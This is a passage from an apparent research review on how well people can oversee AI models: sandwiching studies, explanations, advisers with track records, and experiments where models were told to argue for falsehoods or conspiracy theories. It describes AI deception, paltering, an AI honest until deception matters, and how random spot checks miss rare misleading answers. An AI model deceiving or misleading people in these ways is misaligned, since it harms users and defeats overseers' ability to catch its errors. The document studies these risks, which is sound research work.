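People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They closed 55 percent of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the benchmark on the exam questions, and 63 percent on the stories. Both benchmarks came from earlier research, and the 90 percent benchmark for the exam questions was an estimate of how a committee of experts would do.

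The results come from just eight people, four for each type of question. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring too high alone (84 and 89 percent). This was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI, but it also removed the people the AI was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which an overseer wouldn't.

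The AI raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy rose from 57 to 75. When the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99 percent, its answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants reported cross-examining the AI, for example by asking about each option separately or restarting the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found little sign that this helped on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they asked the AI nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but the story questions did not.

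Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. A rough calculation shows how well this simple strategy could work. Suppose people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2 percent then implies

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.572,\qquad k\approx 0.43.$$

If they accept the AI's answer on everything else, and it is right 57.2 percent of the time there too, their accuracy becomes

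$$0.43+0.57\times 0.572\approx 0.756.$$

The participants actually scored 75.4 percent. The close match is partly luck, since questions that people can't answer may also be harder for the AI. But the calculation shows that people and an AI can do better together than either does alone, without anyone checking the AI's claims. That advantage would disappear if the AI knew everything the people knew.

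The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People also send more messages when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often whatever strategy they use. The story results are better evidence of real checking, because participants couldn't have known the plots beforehand. Several asked the AI for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

### Questioning an AI about unfamiliar subjects

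Recchia and colleagues designed their first study, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, so that participants' prior knowledge would help little. People who had talked to an AI were right 71 percent of the time, while the answers the AI had given in advance were right 75 percent of the time. The researchers had taught participants the cross-examination techniques from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and told them that the AI, GPT-3.5, was usually right. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

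Each participant faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly in advance, and according to the published counts, 72 of the 192 got it right. Given their overall accuracy, participants must have agreed with the AI about 82 percent of the time when its advance answer was right and 62.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. They were less accurate than the AI's advance answers because they rejected about 100 correct answers and only 72 wrong ones.

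The half who had first read the AI's arguments for both answers moved less toward the AI's answer. They were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. This group was not reliably more accurate overall.

In 40 of the 72 successes, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or an AI that was consistently mistaken.

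### What time and web search add

These participants had no outside source to check the AI against. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some idea of what a search engine can add. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after adjusting for problems they recognized in hindsight.

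This is close to a worst case for web search, since the questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching. But expert benchmarks can also be unreliable. An experimenter who relied on one of these experts would have the wrong answer to about a third of the questions.

Giving judges much more time may not be enough. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

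### Researching an answer the AI has already given

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people both an AI's answer and time to check it. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and updated again. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was usually right. Half of them also received six questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

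Participants were right 74 percent of the time without the research questions and 73 percent with them. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer and doing no research.

Ten other people used web search without the AI's help. They also averaged 73 percent, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58. Seeing the answers may have helped people who were bad at research and held back those who were good at it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to this group, and its average is uncertain by about nine points either way because it had only ten people.

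More worryingly, on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes fit that explanation. One wrote that nothing they found had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so they could only conclude it was correct.

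Becoming more confident after finding no contradiction can be reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and a search exposes half its mistakes without ever casting doubt on a correct answer. Someone who searches and finds nothing wrong should raise their confidence in the answer to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times 0.5}\approx 86\%.$$

But they should also abandon the mistaken answers that the search exposes, which would lower their average confidence in wrong answers from 75 to 43 percent. In the study, that average rose, so participants were giving too much weight to searches that found no problem.

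That doesn't settle why they did so. All the wrong answers came from the same 12 questions, and the web pages people found on those subjects may have been misleading. Some participants may also have started giving more weight to the AI's general reliability. A cleaner test of confirmation bias would compare people who saw the AI's answer before doing their research with people who saw it only afterwards.

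Two attempts to improve participants' research had little success. In the second wave of the study, 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The AI's research questions reduced participants' trust in it when it was right but not when it was wrong. Specialists thought only 39 percent of the questions written for GPT-4's 12 mistakes were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

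### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

If people look for support for an answer they have already seen, it may help to give them the AI's evidence without its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on a fact-checking task. Participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Overall, a separate AI fact-checker did this better than people. But the researchers focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least certain, and it was right on only 60.5 percent of those.

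People working alone were right about 69 percent of the time on those sentences. Their accuracy rose to 73 percent when they saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had selected. Most of the gain came on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent, and accuracy on the others did not detectably fall. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

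By a later round, participants had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were alone.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people who had seen its evidence everywhere else. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone. They measured confidence by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. That works if an AI's mistakes are inconsistent, but an AI that was deliberately misleading people could give the same false verdict every time.

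### Whether the person or the AI is better at the task

These mixed results fit a pattern in research on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

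When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, people working with it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. For example, one of the experiments included two tasks on which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

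Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots, but newer ones show similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results. People working with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because relatively few of the experiments had tested the AI alone.

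An overseer may still have to make the final decision even when the AI alone would be more accurate, because an overseer who accepts every answer can't catch an AI that misleads people on the few questions that matter most. But the averages show that having an assistant isn't enough to make a judge a reliable check on the AI.

### When a better-equipped judge can serve as a benchmark

Judgments made with extra help are a good benchmark when the help supplies what the original judge lacked. A judge who hasn't read a story mainly needs the story, but 20 minutes with a search engine isn't enough for a judge who doesn't know evidence law. Experimenters can check whether the help is enough by first testing their benchmark judges on similar questions with known answers.

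Such a test can also identify the best judges. Among the ten people who used only web search, scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points on 48 questions, so some were better researchers than others.

Benchmark judges should also reach their verdicts before seeing the AI's answer. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study had more information and were more accurate than people who had never talked to the AI, but they ended up agreeing with 62.5 percent of the wrong answers the AI had given in advance. An experimenter who used their verdicts as the benchmark would have counted most of the AI's mistakes as sound advice.

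Even judges who work independently need a test with known answers to show that they are reliable. There may be no such test for questions on which no human expert knows more than the AI.

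## Misleading explanations and telling good AI advice from bad

Many overseers will have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer based on little more than the AI's own explanation. A good explanation can expose the weakness of a bad answer, which helps overseers tell good answers from bad ones. But an explanation can also make every answer sound better, so people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

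### How trust can pass for discernment

Accuracy alone may not reveal which of these has happened. Suppose people accept 70 percent of an AI's right answers to yes-or-no questions and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures by ten points. Discernment, the gap between the two figures, stays at 20 points. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, accuracy still rises from 66 to 72 percent, because most of the extra answers people accept are right. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy stays at 60 percent. Researchers therefore need to include plenty of wrong advice and report separately how people respond to it.

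Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help people, but the AI alone did better than the people using it. Those people could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were: judging whether beer or book reviews were positive, and answering law-school admission questions. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84 percent of the time and participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent, so always agreeing with the AI wouldn't earn the bonus. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's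 answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, since explanations slightly improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could have caught those mistakes unaided. They also saw the correct answer after every review, so they may have learned to discount the AI.

### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. They argue that explanations can reduce overreliance if checking them takes little effort. They treat overreliance as a choice. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check.

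In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, where working alone took much more effort, but not in easy ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand or a correct answer paid more. Mazes are a favourable case, though, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Someone reading an AI's account of a medical trial has no comparable way to check it.

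*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of factual claims. People had written these claims from Wikipedia to fool other people. Participants saw either the claim alone, the claim with ten relevant Wikipedia passages, or the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time. The last column of the table is the share of people who reached ChatGPT's verdict when it was right, minus the share who reached it when it was wrong. Only the people in the last row had seen that verdict.

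| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 22 points |

Passages did more than explanations to help people tell true claims from false ones, although the two look equally useful in the first column. If ChatGPT had been right only half the time, the same response rates would give 61 percent accuracy with explanations and 66.5 percent with passages. These estimates are rough because each group had just 16 people. People needed one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages.

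Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, much like a one-round debate. This reduced overreliance, but people still did no better than with the passages. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune by citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one had.

### Deliberately false explanations

ChatGPT's wrong verdicts in that study were its own mistakes, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) generated false explanations on purpose for *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a label saying "true" or "false", and others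 also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the experiment tested something close to the best deceptive explanations GPT-3 could produce.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than wrong labels alone did. This is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled people, because everyone in the comparison saw a wrong verdict and was randomly assigned to see it with or without an explanation.

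The paper's title refers to a weaker result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and they measured the size of each change regardless of direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point toward the truth but three points away from it. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes even if honest ones were equally convincing.

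People were less likely to believe a false headline when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support the verdict, so some were probably checking the reasoning. Checking the reasoning wouldn't protect them from a valid argument with false premises. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking showed no clear resistance either. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

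An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia, and one of its examples gets the facts backwards. It lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so a participant who believed the explanation would have been right but would have been counted as deceived. The error doesn't affect the main results.

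### Advisers with a track record

People who can't judge an explanation might still learn from experience which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this with an AI adviser that built up a record over four conversations. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it then persuaded participants.

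| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

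Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The consistently wrong adviser's lead over the helpful one in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

People learned from feedback, but not enough. In the first experiment, the consistently wrong adviser still persuaded 61 percent of participants, although they had just seen it give four wrong answers in a row. Every question had two options, so anyone who had spotted the pattern could have answered correctly by choosing the opposite of its advice. Participants had noticed something, because they rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but they didn't act on it consistently.

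In the third experiment, participants started out right and, on average, 95 percent confident, but 67 percent gave in when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Only 38 percent did so when nobody had confirmed the adviser's earlier answers. The 67 percent is a measure of harm, though it may look like well-placed trust in a helpful adviser. Feedback had taught people about the adviser's record, which isn't the same as being able to judge its latest argument. A system that was honest until deception mattered would benefit from this trust.

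Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, where some participants talked to a human adviser instead, participants sided with the AI in 83 percent of first disagreements and with the human advisers in 50 percent. A good record made the AI more persuasive but had little effect on how persuasive the human advisers were, perhaps because they often couldn't explain even a correct answer well.

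Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments to see when true answers were easier to defend. When participants were 50 percent confident in their own answer, the AI's advantage from defending a true answer was about one point. At 90 percent confidence it was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. This exploratory result is only limited reassurance for overseers, because people tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, and 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The advantage also disappeared when the AI named an answer without discussing it, so conversation seems to help people who know enough to test what they hear.

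Even then, participants didn't hold false claims against the adviser. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI won 81 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Participants resisted many of the false claims, yet they relied on the consistently wrong adviser just as much at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

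Participants also couldn't tell deception from error. After the first experiment, people with the consistently wrong adviser rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The model had followed an instruction to mislead them. An overseer who mistook deception for error might correct the false claims and keep trusting the system.

The conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. People with more at stake might have learned faster.

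### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let them decline. Its five experiments asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong.

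In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the third experiment, which reminded those participants of the payments before every question. The share of wrong answers is calculated as 100 percent minus the two published figures.

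| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With payments, people consulted the AI less and were right more often, but they still rarely declined. On these figures, the average participant lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. The fourth experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, with similar results. In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence. When there were no payments, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

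Participants didn't know the AI was almost always wrong, and someone whose usual chatbot answers most factual questions correctly has reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know." This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that the AI's errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The experiments show how strongly people defer to an AI that fails where they don't expect it to, but not whether "I don't know" would disappear as completely with an AI that was usually right. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, so some of the people who "declined" without AI may not have been trying.

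An experiment that records only answers can miss this loss. Suppose 100 people face a yes-or-no question, and without AI 30 would be right, 30 would be wrong and 40 would say they don't know. An AI then persuades 20 of those 40 of the right answer and the other 20 of the wrong one. If the experiment had required an answer from the start, the 40 would have guessed, so about 50 people would have been right before the AI's advice and 50 after it. The AI would seem to have had no effect, even though 20 more people now believe something false and the 40 who would have asked for a second opinion no longer see a need for one.

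Asking for confidence recovers some of this information, but it may change how people behave. In the second experiment, people without AI declined only 17 percent of questions when there were no payments, and the researchers suspected that rating their confidence had encouraged them to guess. Letting people answer "I don't know" and attaching a payoff to that answer is more direct. With equal rewards and penalties, a participant should answer only when more than 50 percent sure. If a wrong approval did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, an overseer should approve only when at least 90 percent sure.

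The judges who set an informed benchmark also need to be able to answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question. If they reach that conclusion after studying all the available evidence, an AI that leaves people certain of either answer has moved them away from the better-informed judgment. A benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" would count half of those people as correct.

### What feedback adds to an explanation

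An explanation comes from the system whose reliability is in question. If that system can argue equally convincingly for right and wrong answers, readers can't tell from its explanations which answers are right. Feedback comes from outside the system and depends on whether the answer was correct. The most useful explanations are also partly independent of the system, because they refer to evidence that exists regardless of what the AI claims, such as the walls of the maze or the Wikipedia passages.

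Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is rare outside experiments. Advice about diet or a career may take years to prove wrong. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. Experiments that reveal the correct answer after every question, as Bansal and colleagues' review tasks did, may therefore make people look more discerning than they would be at work.

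An overseer could create feedback by checking a random sample of an AI's answers thoroughly. This works well against frequent errors and poorly against rare ones. If an AI misleads people on 1 percent of questions, the chance that 50 random checks include even one of those cases is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

The other 61 percent of the time, the overseer sees 50 good answers and has reason to trust the AI more. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, four good answers were enough for most people to give up something they had been right about.

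## Persuasion experiments that assign the AI a true or a false side

An AI that can persuade people of false beliefs may be even better at persuading them of true ones. Researchers test this by having the same AI argue for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others. The AI should be more persuasive on the true side if people respond mainly to the quality of the evidence, and about equally persuasive on both sides if they respond mainly to confident, fluent argument.

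### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human persuaders who had money at stake. In the first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. A fifth worked alone. The rest chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

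| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone answered correctly 70.2 percent of the time. Claude raised that accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for a falsehood. Because correct answers earned money, Claude's true advice raised people's expected earnings and its false advice lowered them.

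Claude's false advice was about as persuasive as its true advice. False advice lowered people's accuracy by 15 points and true advice raised it by only 12, but people who are already right 70 percent of the time have less room to improve than to get worse, as the researchers acknowledge. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, true advice moved the group by 0.69 and false advice by 0.65.

Another published figure suggests that Claude was more persuasive when its advice was true. People reportedly chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right, but their accuracy on those questions was 82.4 percent, and the two numbers should match. With the higher figure, true advice would have moved the group by 1.19. The experiment is good evidence that Claude could both inform and mislead people, but it doesn't show which it did better.

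A follow-up used another model, DeepSeek v3, and added some new questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose from 75.3 to 83.6 percent with true advice and fell to 57.8 percent with false advice. Here false advice had the larger effect even in log-odds, changing accuracy by 0.80, compared with 0.51 for true advice.

With each question in the quiz, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude, while their acceptance of right answers showed no clear decline. After staying at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, people went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People here apparently held false claims against Claude, which is somewhat encouraging because participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments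 didn't hold them against their adviser unless someone told them the correct answers.

The human persuaders may have been a weak comparison group. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, even though they were paid for results.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that people had already thought about. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then promoted the theory to half of them and debunked it for the other half. An automated fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so the debunking AI was nearly always on the true side.

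The researchers chose people who were uncertain about the theories because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. If they had debunked theories for believers and promoted them to sceptics, they couldn't have told whether a difference in results came from the arguments or from the people.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point scale, and, for conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, the share of its supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false.

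| AI | Change after promotion | Change after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When the models could lie, arguing for the truth didn't consistently shift average belief more than arguing against it. The samples were large enough that the 95 percent confidence intervals limit any advantage for debunking to about 1 point in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Among the newer models, Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote them.

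In the first and fourth experiments, changes of at least 40 points were more common after debunking than after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people that far, while promotion moved only 7 percent. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But part of the difference may come from the scale. People started at about 55 on average, which left 45 points of room to rise and 55 to fall, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40.

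Participants in the first two experiments thought better of the AI when it was misleading them. In the first, they rated the strength of the promoting AI's arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI's, and they found the promoting AI more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more after promotion than after debunking. Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for spreading false beliefs.

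People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent AI users shifted less. Political views and age had no reliable effect.

### What people believed after a correction

It would have been unethical to let participants leave the study believing what the AI had told them, so everyone who had heard an AI promote a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterward, they rated their belief again.

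One participant in the second experiment was 49 percent sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after the correction.

This was an extreme case, but the averages followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

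The correction comes close to the counterfactual test because the same person gives one judgment after the AI's influence and another with better information. It resembles Lau and Redlawsk's second look at a vote, except that these participants learned which of the earlier claims were false. If the corrected belief is the better-informed one, the AI in the first experiment left people about 19 points away from it. The 13.6-point rise understates the harm, because with better information people would have believed the theory less than they did at the start.

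The fourth experiment gave a correction to the debunking group as well. The correction reversed the effect of promotion but preserved the effect of debunking. Before it, the AI had moved beliefs by similar amounts in both directions, so the average changes didn't show which effect would last once people had better information.

A sceptic could argue that people simply believed whichever AI spoke last. Participants also had to confirm that they had probably heard false claims, which put pressure on them to lower their ratings. The effect of debunking survived correction, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the second AI had less reason to argue with a debunker whose case was mostly true. A stronger test would give some people a false correction of accurate claims. If their beliefs moved just as far, the correction would be a poor proxy for better-informed judgment.

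There is also some evidence that the correction didn't undo all of the promotion's effect. Because participants were randomly assigned to a side, both groups should have ended with about the same average belief if they had been equally well informed. But in the first experiment, people who heard the promotion and then the correction finished 5.8 points below their starting belief, while people who heard only the debunking finished 12.1 points below. In the second, the drops were 3.2 and 12.9 points. The groups therefore differed by roughly 6 to 10 points.

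Some of that gap may be lasting influence from the promotion, since the correction targeted false claims and could have left true but misleading ones in place. The debunking may also have pushed people too far, since the debunking AI was allowed to lie too. In the first experiment, 12 percent of its supporting claims were false, so some people may have reached a more accurate belief for bad reasons.

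The correction came minutes after the lies, from a second AI that had the transcript and the first AI's instructions to mislead. An overseer would rarely have an adviser with that information. The result shows that people can recover when someone identifies the falsehoods for them, but it provides little evidence about how they would find the falsehoods themselves.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

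In the third conspiracy experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief after promotion from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. The two promotion figures come from separately recruited groups, and the group in the third experiment was about 11 years younger on average. But the third experiment randomly assigned people to debunking or promotion, and within it debunking was clearly more effective.

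The instruction worked partly because the model stopped doing what the researchers asked. In 15 percent of conversations, it didn't try to promote the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. The average rise in the remaining 85 percent must then have been about

$$\frac{4.55+0.148\times 14.4}{0.852}\approx 7.8\text{ points}.$$

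A little under half the reduction came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue its side, and the rest came from weaker arguments. Among conversations in which the model would have argued for the theory if asked, debunking still beat promotion by about 3 points, though the difference was barely significant.

Mostly accurate claims still produced a substantial rise of nearly 8 points, which Costello and colleagues attribute to paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, someone promoting a theory that a government is hiding a disease could describe a real cover-up from the 1950s, mention that some records are still classified and leave the listener to draw the conclusion. A fact-checker who assessed the claims one at a time would pass all of them. The dishonest consultants in the hidden-text debates misled judges in much the same way, by quoting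 real lines and leaving out others.

Even when the AI could lie, its persuasiveness didn't depend on lies. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Gemini was also less effective than Claude at promoting belief, although more than twice as large a share of Gemini's claims were false.

### Persuasiveness and the accuracy of claims

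Most political questions have no known answer, so an experimenter can't measure a truth advantage on them but can still check the AI's individual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

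About 81 percent of the claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. For example, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people 3.5 points further than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

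The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. The facts-and-evidence instruction therefore exposed listeners to more accurate claims (at least 15, compared with fewer than 8) and more inaccurate ones (about 10, compared with fewer than 3), so the same conversation could leave someone both better informed and more misinformed.

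Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the false claims were a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than the cause of the persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones didn't make the models more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

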